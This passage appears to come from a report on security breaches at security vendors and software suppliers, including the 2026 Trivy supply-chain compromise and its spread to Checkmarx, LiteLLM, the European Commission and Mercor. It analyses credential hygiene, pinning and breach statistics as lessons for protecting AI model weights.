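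The error rate was tiny, but one missed credential can be enough to let an intruder in, and four still worked. After the second intrusion, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined almost 5,000 machines and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from a new data centre in São Paulo back to the manufacturers for inspection, although the intruder had tried and failed to get in there.

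CISA had fewer credentials to deal with but was slower. GitGuardian found the contractor's repository on 14 May 2026 and got it taken down within 26 hours, but KrebsOnSecurity reported that the cloud keys kept working for another 48 hours. On 20 May another researcher, Dylan Ayrey, pointed out that a leaked key still gave full access to every code repository in CISA's main GitHub organisation. Anyone holding it could have read private code and taken over the build pipelines. CISA revoked the key only after KrebsOnSecurity passed on the warning. The agency eventually replaced every credential in the environments the contractor had administered, including those that had not leaked.

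GitGuardian had already sent nine automatic emails about the secrets, without success. KrebsOnSecurity reported that CISA ignored them, but GitGuardian's alerts normally go to the account that published the secret, so they may have reached only the contractor. Researcher Guillaume Valadon also tried a coordination centre and personal contacts before turning to a reporter. He says a company isn't really in control of a credential it can't replace quickly, and he advises other organisations to rehearse rotation before they need it.

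Delay was particularly dangerous because criminals watch the same public feed of GitHub changes that researchers do. Ayrey told KrebsOnSecurity that some of the most sensitive secrets went online only in late April. They were therefore exposed for about three weeks rather than the full six months, but three weeks is still far longer than an automated search needs.

### One supplier, many security companies

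Two thefts in 2025 and 2026 hit dozens of security companies through products unrelated to security. One went through Drift, a chat tool from the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift connects to customers' sales and support records at Salesforce using OAuth tokens, credentials that let one online service act inside another on a customer's behalf. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, moved from there into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. In August the intruder used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations, by Google's count. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Cloudflare, Proofpoint and Tenable were among the security companies affected.

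The records were mostly business contacts and support messages. Customers sometimes paste passwords and cloud keys into these messages, and Google's investigators found that the intruder searched the stolen text for them. Cloudflare searched its own stolen messages, found 104 of its access tokens and replaced them all. Salesloft cancelled Drift's tokens and took the product offline. It has not publicly explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

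The Klue theft was similar, except that the lapse behind it is on record. Klue collects information about its customers' competitors and connects to the customers' Salesforce databases. According to Paubox, which summarises Klue's statement and press reports, an attacker got in on 12 June 2026 with an old credential belonging to one of Klue's integration tools, then took OAuth tokens and used them to copy customers' data. The companies that confirmed losses include Huntress, HackerOne, Recorded Future, Tanium, Snyk, Jamf, Abnormal Security and Netskope. LastPass also lost customer data, but not password vaults, *Security News This Week* reported. Klue revoked the credential and the tokens, removed code that the attacker had added, and began reviewing how it manages credentials.

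These cases provide little evidence about whether attackers prefer security companies. The victims had bought a sales tool, and they would presumably have lost the same data in any other industry. The cases do show that a company's exposure depends partly on credentials it has given to suppliers and may have forgotten about, so a security company with excellent defences can still lose data this way.

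The cPGuard attack of November 2026 fits the payoff argument far better. cPGuard is a security suite for web-hosting servers, and its maker, OPSSHIELD, distributes updates that run with full administrator rights. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an attacker uploaded false updates on 2 November, and about 2,950 customer servers installed them over roughly the next 70 minutes. The false update collected password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), administrator keys, cloud-storage keys and records of typed commands, and it left a hidden way back in. The attacker separately stole the names, addresses and password hashes of about 7,900 customers from OPSSHIELD's billing server.

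The attacker first opened a customer account under a false name and installed a free trial to see how the product worked. The poisoned update came about ten hours after the first probe. OPSSHIELD attributed this speed to AI tools. That is plausible, but the company offered no direct evidence, and a breached company has an incentive to portray its attacker as unusually well equipped.

How the attacker got the key for uploading updates is still unknown. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) refers only to compromised credentials, and the company's logs did not record the request that gave the attacker control of the billing server. OPSSHIELD has since revoked the key, replaced every key and password on its own servers and strengthened its login protection. It also released an update that removes the hidden access. The update had to reach customers through the same channel as the attack,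 which requires a good deal of trust from them. Microsoft describes how attackers had exploited the same kind of trust in March 2026, when they compromised the scanner Trivy and two related tools.

The number of servers, about 2,950, probably overstates the harm that can be proved. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that investigators confirmed the attacker had retrieved 32 files from OPSSHIELD's server, where the update had sent the data it collected. The owners of all the servers still had to assume the attacker had their data, because an administrator key that might have been stolen must be replaced.

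### What held

1Password was breached again in November 2026, this time directly. 1Password (2026) disclosed that an attacker took over an employee's work GitHub account, read private source code and pushed malicious code to the company's servers, which then downloaded customer records. The records included names, email addresses and the tokens in some invitation and account-recovery emails. The attacker also got into the build pipeline, which held credentials for the company's infrastructure. 1Password revoked the stolen token, removed the access the attacker had created, replaced every internal credential the attacker might have seen and tightened controls on GitHub and the pipeline.

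1Password says the attacker did not reach the vaults where customers keep their passwords. The vaults are protected mainly by their design. The customer's device encrypts the vault with keys derived from an account password and a long random Secret Key, and 1Password stores neither, so an attacker who copied every vault on its servers would find them practically impossible to open. LastPass also encrypted most vault contents, but it derived the key from the master password alone, so a thief could keep guessing at weak passwords for years. Hanson (2026), in *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack*, also contrasts the two breaches, but on the simpler ground that LastPass lost a copy of its vault data and 1Password says it did not.

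Encryption wouldn't protect vaults from an attacker who could change 1Password's apps, because the altered apps could collect customers' passwords as they typed them. The company's claim that a breach of its systems can't expose vault contents therefore also depends on keeping attackers out of the apps. This attacker had already put malicious code on the company's servers and reached its build pipeline. 1Password says the apps and browser extensions were unaffected but doesn't say why. A separate approval step or signing key may protect them, or the company may have caught the attacker in time. Only a separate step or key would protect customers from a more patient attacker.

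The stolen email tokens are a smaller example of a second layer of protection working. To open an account with a token, the attacker would also need to log in through the customer's company or enter a six-digit code sent to the customer's email address. Six digits allow a million combinations. 1Password has now switched to codes of ten letters and numbers, which allow about 3.7 quadrillion even if case is ignored.

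Simple restrictions also worked at Okta and Cloudflare. In the 2025 Drift theft, the attacker tried to use Okta's token but failed because Okta had limited it to certain network addresses. At Cloudflare in 2023, the intruder had working credentials and reached the wiki and code store, but couldn't get into the systems that carry customers' traffic because those required a physical security key. Both measures limit what an attacker can do when a credential is eventually stolen.

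An AI company can copy those restrictions, but not all of 1Password's design. 1Password can store a vault without ever reading it, but a company that serves a model has to load the weights on its own chips in usable form, so its systems must contain a key that unlocks them.

### Cause or first step

The table shows which common hygiene failures were reported in each of the twelve cases. "Perhaps" means the published account suggests a lapse without establishing it. A dash means the account mentions no such lapse, though one may still have occurred.

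| Case | Credential outlived its purpose | Incomplete or slow rotation | Personal device or account | No second factor | Control not everywhere | Known flaw unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| RSA, 2011 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bit9, 2013 | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| LastPass, 2022 | – | Perhaps | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
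| Okta, 2023 | – | – | Yes | Perhaps | – | – |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Klue, 2026 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| CISA, 2026 | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| cPGuard, 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 1Password, 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

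Eight of the twelve cases involve at least one clear hygiene failure, most commonly a failure to rotate credentials. DigiNotar, Cloudflare and CISA all failed to cancel credentials when they already knew about a leak or an intrusion, and LastPass may have done the same. These organisations were trying to find every affected credential at short notice, without a complete list.

Hygiene failures turn up in most of these breaches, but they were clearly the way in for only four: DigiNotar's old web software, Okta's saved password, Cloudflare's missed credentials and Klue's old credential. The lapse at Bit9 left some machines unprotected after the attackers had already entered. Microsoft's failure to retire a key is not known to have helped anyone steal it, but it meant that the stolen key still worked in 2023. CISA's leak was serious, but no intruder is known to have used it.

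Several of the attackers were also very capable. The LastPass intruder identified the four engineers who had the necessary access and hacked the home computer of one of them. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that researchers had linked the group behind the Microsoft theft to the RSA break-in twelve years earlier. Cloudflare believed that its intruder worked for a government. For attackers like these, the lapse was probably just the easiest of several ways in. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the group would no doubt have tried something else.

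Basic security hygiene is still useful against skilled attackers. Another route might have taken them longer, required a zero-day or made them easier to detect. RSA's attackers did use a zero-day, and they still needed further steps to reach SecurID. For an AI company worried about a determined state, ordinary precautions are best seen as a way to make theft take more time and resources. Klue's attacker is more likely to have been an opportunist. The group that claimed the theft threatened to publish the data unless it was paid. A criminal who can't get into one such company can move on to the next, so cancelling the old credential might have been enough to prevent the theft.

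### How far to trust the accounts

Victims write under pressure from customers, lawyers and shareholders, often before they know what happened. Their first statements have tended to understate the damage. LastPass said in August 2022 that it had seen no access to customer data or vaults, then admitted in December that someone had copied vault backups. Okta first counted the affected customers at under 1%, then found that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used its support system. The companies may have been honest each time, since investigators usually uncover a breach in stages. But these revisions are a reason to treat 1Password's account as provisional. Hanson notes that the company has not said how many customers were affected, how the attacker took over the employee's account or who was responsible. Jones (2026) reports in *1Password says hacker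 breached employee GitHub account and stole limited customer data* that the company has promised a detailed analysis, but none had appeared by the start of December.

Some errors in these reports would have lasted without an outside inquiry, which most victims never face. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the signing key had probably escaped, in a file saved after a system crash. It later found no evidence for this, but did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board had repeatedly asked about it.

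Valadon rightly praised CISA's account for admitting a good deal, but its wording needs careful reading. The agency describes its response as swift, although its cloud keys still worked for two days after the repository was gone. It also says that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its environments, according to HSToday. But Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that he had tested the cloud keys and could log in to three accounts with them. CISA may have left out a test that it knew to be harmless, or it may have meant only that nobody used the keys against other organisations' systems. Both readings are reasonable, but they support different conclusions about what CISA's logs can show.

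The cases are also a biased sample because they include only breaches that somebody discovered. Outsiders discovered many of them, including a Gmail user in Iran, the State Department, two of Okta's customers, and a company that scans GitHub. Each noticed because the attacker's actions affected something they could see. Someone who copied a model's weights and ran them in private would give outsiders much less to notice, so the company's own logs might be the only record of the theft. OPSSHIELD's logs did not record how its attacker got in, even though the company knew exactly when the attack had happened and was trying to find out.

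## The Trivy scanner compromise of 2026 and the breaches that followed

In March 2026 attackers took over Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to steal credentials from organisations that ran it. Those credentials led to breaches at another security vendor, the European Commission and, through a popular piece of AI software, a supplier of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Several victims and outside investigators have published accounts, so we can trace the thefts from one organisation to the next.

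### Why a scanner could reach secrets

Trivy is a free, open-source program that checks software for known flaws, maintained by the security vendor Aqua Security. Many organisations run it automatically in their build pipelines to check every new version before release.

Trivy only needs to read code, but if a customer runs every pipeline step in one shared environment, it can also read the credentials used for publishing. An attacker who controls the scanner can steal credentials from many customers this way without any new technique.

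### From a stolen token to a false release

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first theft to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured automation in Trivy's GitHub project and obtained a token with broad permissions. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access. Microsoft (2026) gave the same explanation two days after Aqua did.

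On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines (Aqua's report of the incident also gives the number as 75). They also redirected all seven tags of a second add-on, which installs Trivy, and used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a fake release of the scanner.

Aqua says its team contained the attack at about 20:38, roughly three hours after it began. But according to Aqua's own list of exposure times, customers could still get the altered add-on until 05:40 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after the attack began.

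Aqua had twice in three weeks believed it had shut the attackers out, but on 22 March they returned. They published two more false versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had downloaded certain Trivy packages from the library between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March might have lost credentials.

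Aqua added to its account several times up to 1 April. Robert (2026), who had stopped recommending Trivy pending a full analysis from Aqua, complains that the useful detail arrived thirteen days after the attack, although the first warnings came quickly.

### Movable tags and fixed references

A pipeline has to specify which version of a tool to run. Many pipelines use a tag, a label such as "0.34.0" that the tool's owners attach to a particular copy of the code. The owners can later move the tag to a different copy, and so can anyone who steals their credentials.

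The alternative, called pinning, is to specify the code by its commit hash, a long string of characters calculated from the code and its history. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so the pipeline gets either exactly the same code as before or an error.

Moving the tags let the attackers reach customers who had installed nothing new. If a company had chosen a version of the add-on in 2022 and never changed it, its pipeline would still have fetched the attackers' code on the next run.

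The scans looked normal because the genuine scanner still ran after the attackers' code and produced the results users expected. The attackers had also copied the old authors' names and dates into the project's history. The false versions lacked the GitHub digital signature that the genuine ones carried, but only someone who checked for it would have noticed.

Aqua gives two reasons why the attackers did not move one tag. In one place it credits a GitHub feature that locks releases against change, and in another it says the tag already pointed to the copy they were working from. The second explanation is more believable, since Aqua also reports that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the tags the attackers had moved. Aqua advises relying only on the full hash.

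### Checkmarx and LiteLLM

Checkmarx is a security vendor that maintains KICS, a free scanner that checks the configuration files of cloud systems. (Aqua's account mistakenly calls KICS an Aqua product.) Checkmarx (2026) reports that attackers got into its GitHub repositories through Trivy on 19 March and published malicious versions of its tools on 23 March. The cloud-security company Wiz noted in *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* that KICS was the second popular open-source security scanner to be taken over in five days. Wiz had high confidence that the same group, which calls itself TeamPCP, was responsible for both attacks, partly because the same encryption key appeared in both.

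Checkmarx believes the attackers got in with credentials stolen through Trivy, so they may have targeted it only because its credentials were among those they happened to collect. The compromise of two scanners in five days therefore may not show that the group prefers security tools. The choice of Trivy fits the payoff argument better, because one tool gave access to so many pipelines.

Checkmarx had as much trouble removing the attackers as Aqua did. They copied data from its repositories on 30 March, a week after it discovered them, and published more false versions on 22 April. The criminal group Lapsus$ released the stolen data three days later. On 9 May someone altered another Checkmarx plug-in, using access that the company thinks dates from March. Checkmarx hired Mandiant, a Google-owned firm, to investigate. Mandiant found that the attackers had not reached Checkmarx's production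 systems, and it saw no activity inside the company after 22 April. The May change doesn't contradict that finding, because it went through an outside service account, but it was just as dangerous to customers who installed the plug-in.

The first public reports also understated the damage. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, found that the attackers had compromised all 91 tags of a second Checkmarx tool, not just one version. Checkmarx has since said that the malicious files did not replace older, safe versions, but this seems to be true only of the April attack.

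LiteLLM is a free library that lets programs send requests to more than a hundred AI models through a single interface. It is downloaded nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two fake versions to PyPI, the public store for Python software, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

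LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, think that a compromised copy of Trivy in their own pipeline gave the attackers the publishing credentials. They list three contributing faults:

- Every step of the pipeline shared one environment.
- Long-lived publishing credentials sat in that environment, where any step could read them.
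- The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it to a known version.

Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the theft or made it much harder. LiteLLM pinned the software inside its official customer package, and customers who used that package were unaffected, but it was less careful with the scanner in its own pipeline. It has since separated the pipeline's steps and begun replacing long-lived credentials. Forgotten LiteLLM keys remain a danger, however. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers hijacked a release pipeline in October 2026 with a leaked master key that nobody had revoked.

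The number of organisations harmed through the March versions is uncertain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 affected pipelines, but it relies on a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated. Even if the figures are right, attackers may not have used every exposed credential.

### The European Commission

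The Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March, the day the compromised version was released. They started looking for more secrets the same day and created an extra access key. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, and the Commission disabled the keys the next day.

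By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the account, which supports the Commission's public websites. The data relates to as many as 71 clients of its web-hosting service, 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies.

CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The best evidence is that the Commission was running a compromised version of the scanner at the time. The timing and the attackers' interest in Amazon credentials also fit, although many attackers who target cloud services want those credentials.

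ShinyHunters, an extortion gang, published the data on 28 March and claimed to have copied mail servers, confidential documents and contracts. CERT-EU has confirmed only names, usernames, email addresses and about 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of the emails are automated notices with little content, but some may quote messages from members of the public. CERT-EU was still examining the databases when it published its findings, so the gang's claim about confidential documents remains unresolved.

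The stolen key also had management rights over other Commission accounts. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them, but nothing in its description of the breach suggests that the key's permissions would have stopped them.

### Mercor and its customers

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack and hired outside investigators.

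Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). The gang released a sample that appeared to contain internal chat messages and support tickets. The Record reported that Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about these claims. Fortune described reports that the thieves had obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects, but stressed that these reports were unconfirmed.

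SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that it is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. The gang might have broken in separately, in which case some of Mercor's losses would be unrelated to Trivy. But Lapsus$ also published the data stolen from Checkmarx, and ShinyHunters published the Commission's data, so TeamPCP was probably passing stolen data, or at least access, to other groups.

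Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and that a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

A data supplier has no obvious need for its customers' model weights, and the reported losses don't include any. The customers worried that Mercor's files might reveal their training methods. Their own defences could do little to protect this information once it was on a supplier's systems.

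By July, Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), whose headline attributed Mercor's loss of Meta to the breach. If investors were willing to pay that much, the breach did little lasting damage to Mercor's value. That gives other suppliers little reason to spend more on security, and it fits Anderson and Moore's view that much of the harm from a security lapse falls on others.

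### TanStack, CrowdSec and GitHub

On 11 May TeamPCP attacked again, this time through TanStack, a set of free tools for building web applications. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). These versions stole credentials from the machines that installed them. TanStack traced the attack to its own automation, which had given too much permission to a code change proposed by an outsider. This therefore seems to be a separate attack by the same group, not a further result of the Trivy thefts.

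TanStack's pipeline requested a new, short-lived publishing credential for each release. Rather than stealing a credential, the attackers got their code to run inside the pipeline, where it could request one. LiteLLM and Checkmarx were right to turn to short-lived credentials after March, but these offer little protection against an attacker who controls the pipeline.

Outside researchers noticed the false packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own monitoring had not flagged them, and TanStack admitted that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malicious code hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

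Several companies lost code or credentials as a result. OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral reported affected employee devices, and attackers stole all the code repositories of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs had detected the attack on the first day and replaced every credential it thought was exposed. "We missed one," its security chief wrote in the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Its security team learned of the theft five days after the attack from a ransom demand, which the company refused to pay.

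On 22 May, an attacker copied about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company that compiles lists of malicious internet addresses. The attacker used a token from the GitHub account of a departing employee, whose access CrowdSec had left open so that the employee could finish some work. CrowdSec believes the TanStack attack compromised this person's laptop. The company closed the account three days after the theft but didn't learn of the copying until September, when the code appeared on an online forum (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories*, 2026).

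CrowdSec had already removed the employee's other access, so this was a deliberate exception to a working procedure. A competent reviewer would probably still have objected, or at least asked for a managed laptop and an early end date. TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) points out the related risk that disabling someone's company login may not cancel the tokens they created.

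In its first statement, on 17 September, CrowdSec (2026) said that no client data, names or other personal details had leaked, but a day later it reported that the files included the email addresses of 83 users and the names and email addresses of 51 potential investors. The company also found no trace of the token in the GitHub logs it could check, so it needed GitHub's help to reconstruct what had happened.

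GitHub itself had lost data by then. The TanStack attack had exposed the credentials of a developer of Nx Console, a popular code editor add-on. Attackers used the credentials to publish a malicious version of the add-on, and a GitHub employee installed it, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise*. The malicious version was available for about 18 minutes on one marketplace and 36 on another, according to Windows Report's *GitHub Links Internal Repository Breach To TanStack Supply-Chain Attack*.

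The thieves claimed to have taken about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub's security chief called this figure "directionally consistent" with its investigators' findings (*Investigation update*, 2026), which confirms the rough scale but not the exact number. GitHub said it had no evidence of harm to customers' own repositories, though some of its internal ones contain excerpts from support conversations. It replaced its most important credentials within about two days. It also replaced the key that customers use to verify updates to GitHub's self-hosted product.

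### Where each theft could have been stopped

A complete credential rotation at Aqua after 1 March would have had the widest effect, because it would have cut off the access the attackers used on 19 March. They might have found another way in, but they would have had to start over against a team that was already alert.

Victims later in the chain of breaches also had some time to act. The table shows the time between the exposure of credentials and the first known serious damage.

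| Victim | Credentials exposed | First serious damage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmarx | 19 March | False releases, 23 March | 4 days |
| LiteLLM | 19 March or later | False releases, 24 March | Up to 5 days |
| European Commission | 19 March | Data copied, by 24 March | Up to 5 days |
| Grafana Labs | 11 May | Repositories copied, from 14 May | 3 days |
| Nx Console, then GitHub | 11 May or later | GitHub employee's device compromised, by 18 May | Up to 7 days |
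| CrowdSec | 11 May or later | Repositories copied, 22 May | Up to 11 days |

Aqua published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March, so Checkmarx and LiteLLM had three or four days in which replacing their credentials might have prevented the false releases, provided they saw the warning. Trivy is free to download, and Aqua has no list of its users and no way to contact them all. Acting quickly would have helped the Commission less, because the attackers created their own key on the first day, and it would have kept working if only the stolen key had been cancelled.

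Pinning would have protected pipelines from the moved tags, but not an organisation that updated to the false release, as the Commission did. Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have helped in that case, because most of the false releases in these attacks disappeared within hours, and the Trivy packages on Docker Hub within about four days. LiteLLM plans to introduce such a waiting period. Waiting alone would not have protected pipelines from the moved tags, because some of them named versions that were already years old.

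Waiting delays urgent security fixes too. But a delay of a few days still fits within the update deadlines in RAND's SL2, and a company can make exceptions for flaws under active attack. Waiting also depends on someone else finding the problem first. If researchers had taken two weeks to notice the false TanStack packages, a delay of a few days would have achieved nothing.

Limiting what the scanner can reach is the most dependable remedy because it works even if everyone upstream makes a mistake. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate environment that held no publishing credentials, the compromised scanner would have had far less to steal. The Commission could have given its pipeline a key with fewer rights, which CERT-EU recommends along with alerts for unexpected access to secrets. Checkmarx advises customers to let build machines contact only approved internet addresses. This makes it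 harder to send stolen credentials out, but build machines usually need to reach services such as GitHub, which a thief can also use.

### Why Aqua's commercial product escaped

Aqua reports no sign that the attack affected its commercial security platform, which includes Trivy. The platform's build pipeline, credentials and signing systems are separate from those of the open-source project. Aqua copies new versions of Trivy into the platform only after a delay and a security review, and it never copied the false release.

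This claim comes from Aqua itself, although the company worked with the incident-response firm Sygnia, and it covers only the product, not the whole company. The attackers exposed internal Aqua repositories on 22 March. Phoenix Security reports that they defaced all 44 repositories in one of Aqua's private GitHub organisations, revealing proprietary code and details of the company's infrastructure. This material could help someone plan a later attack even if it contained no working credentials.

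Aqua's paying customers normally get Trivy's new features later than free users do, and in March that delay kept them safe. The delay and the separate credentials seem to have provided most of the protection. The attack probably didn't test Aqua's security review, because the false release was gone before a review would have been due.

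## Statistics and deliberate tests of security products

Large datasets of breaches can provide some of the information that individual cases lack. The biggest, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data, including investigators, police forces and insurers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws only on the firm's own investigations, on which its staff spent more than 500,000 hours in 2025. Neither sample is random, since both depend on who noticed a breach and whom they told.

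### How intruders get in

Verizon and Mandiant both found that exploiting a software flaw was the most common way attackers got in. Verizon attributed 31% of breaches to it, up from 20% a year earlier, and 13% to abuse of stolen credentials. Security Point Break (2026) notes that the figure for credential abuse fell partly because Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, as a separate category.

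Sources disagree sharply about how often ransomware attacks (which lock up a victim's data for payment) begin with email. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security vendor Sophos, attributes half of attacks to malicious email and phishing. *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), by the cyber insurer At-Bay, reports that none of the insurer's 2025 ransomware claims began with email.

| Source | Cases | Exploited flaw | Stolen or guessed credentials | Deception |
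|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches, leaving out staff errors and misuse | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Mandiant | All investigations | 32% | 9% | 17% |
| Mandiant | Ransomware only | 27% | 30% | Not listed |
| Mandiant | Cloud services only | 6% | 16% | 38% |
| Sophos | Ransomware only | 18% | Not listed | 50% |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of the first step. If an employee types a password into a fake login page linked from an email, and a criminal uses it on the company's remote-access gateway a month later, a survey respondent may blame the email while an insurer's investigator records the gateway. Intruders also sell access to one another. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers used a foothold that another group had established.

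The cloud figures are especially relevant to an AI company, because it may serve its models from rented machines. Exploited flaws account for only 6% of the cloud cases, compared with 23% for voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee or the help desk.

### Old flaws and zero-days

Neither Verizon's headline figure nor Mandiant's separates exploited flaws that the victim should have fixed long ago from those that nobody could have fixed.

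The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often all began as zero-days. They were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which companies use for business records and documents. At least four groups exploited the SAP flaw before a fix came out in April 2025, and six more did afterwards. At least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaw before its fix, and three more did afterwards. So nine of these fifteen groups used a flaw after a fix was available. But counting attackers doesn't measure damage, and one early attacker can do most of it. In the Oracle case, a group began stealing documents from many companies weeks before a fix existed.

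Mandiant also estimates the average time between the release of a fix and the first exploitation of the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 days in 2025, which means that exploitation now starts, on average, a week before the fix is released. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that spies used secretly for months could lower it considerably.

Old flaws are still plentiful. CISA adds a flaw to its public list of exploited flaws only when it has reliable evidence of exploitation and can tell people what to do about it. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, about twice the 21 days that RAND's SL2 allows for production systems. However, the typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to deal with.

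Verizon examined the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers and found that only 23% of the suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured second-factor login. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

These figures support a limited version of the claim that intrusions begin in mundane ways. Even if every exploited flaw had been a zero-day, about two-thirds of the intrusions with a known starting point would have begun some other way. Attackers also use stolen credentials after they get in. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) says that attackers used them in 36% of breaches, nearly three times the share that started with them.

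But a mundane method of entry doesn't always indicate poor security hygiene. A skilled caller can deceive an employee who follows every rule. Conversely, an organization breached through a zero-day may have left many older flaws unpatched, even if the attacker didn't need them. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures", which could describe almost any breach. The share of intrusions that routine precautions would have prevented is still unknown.

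### Edge devices

Security products are more prominent among exploited zero-days than among breaches in general. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, of which 21 (23%) were in security and networking products. Google's threat intelligence group produced the count, and Google also owns Mandiant, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent.

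Attackers frequently targeted Cisco and Fortinet among makers of security and networking equipment. They also repeatedly targeted Ivanti, which makes VPN gateways (equipment that gives remote staff an encrypted connection to the internal network). Many of the flaws came from elementary mistakes, such as failing to check input or to confirm that a user has permission. A zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, can therefore still result from a vendor's lapse.

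Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups involved edge devices and security appliances. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so an intruder can stay on one for a long time. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices, but they think the true number is higher because of this lack of monitoring.

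Mandiant describes one such group, UNC5221, which it links to China. The group used two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months. It collected working credentials from the device's configuration files and then logged in as an employee would. In one case it copied a backup of the system that stored the victim's administrator credentials and extracted the credentials outside the victim's network. After using a zero-day to get in, the group relied on the same kinds of stored secrets that appear in the incident reports.

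A second group, UNC5807, used the network equipment's built-in tools to record passing traffic, which contained unencrypted passwords. Mandiant found that intruders in espionage cases had typically been inside for 122 days before anyone noticed, compared with 14 days across all its cases.

Edge devices still account for a small share of all breaches. In Verizon's 2025 edition, they made up 22% of the targets in breaches that began with an exploited flaw, up from 3% a year earlier, SecurityWeek reported. Since exploited flaws began 20% of breaches that year, roughly 4% of all breaches began with an exploited flaw in an edge device. Positive Technologies gives a similar figure for 2026, with network devices making up 5% of the assets affected.

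The same 2025 edition reports that companies fully fixed about 54% of the edge-device flaws that Verizon tracked, compared with 38% of all the flaws on CISA's list. This is some evidence that companies don't neglect this equipment more than the rest, though they were still too slow to fix it. Mandiant explains that firewalls and gateways are hard to restart because everything behind them depends on them, and some companies leave them out of their patching programmes.

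### What insurers see

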